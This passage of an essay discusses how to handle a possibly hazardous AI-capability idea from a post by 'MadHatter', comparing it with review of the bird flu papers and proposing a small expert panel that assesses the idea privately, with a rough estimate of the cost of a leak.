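People judge their own ideas poorly, and an author who thinks an idea is dangerous usually thought it was important first. A later reviewer of MadHatter's post argued that a person acting alone isn't smart enough to tell whether a hazard's damage could be limited, and favored disclosure through some responsible process over telling nobody or everyone. Breit's committee and the biosecurity board that examined the bird flu papers both took such decisions away from the authors, though the board could only make recommendations.

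Theories of the cortex have no obvious counterpart. In 2023 MadHatter didn't know which US agency considered itself responsible for AI risks. MadHatter guessed that it might be the National Security Agency, but said it was unclear how to contact that agency securely. A suitable reviewer would need to understand neuroscience, machine learning and AI safety, and not want to build the system. Such people are rare, so two or three reviewers with different skills might do better than one. For the hardware estimate, they could include a computational neuroscientist and an engineer who knows how graphics cards handle sparse signals.

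Besides approving or forbidding publication, the reviewers could hear the private argument for a claim such as the hundredfold saving and publish only how much more or less confident it had made them. Funders and policymakers would then have more than the author's word to rely on, and builders would learn little they didn't already know. If each of three reviewers had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the risk of a leak would reduce the expected delay by about 3%, which is about two weeks in the high case and two hours in the low one. Even in the high case, the review would be worth the risk if it made the safety work about 0.25% more productive.
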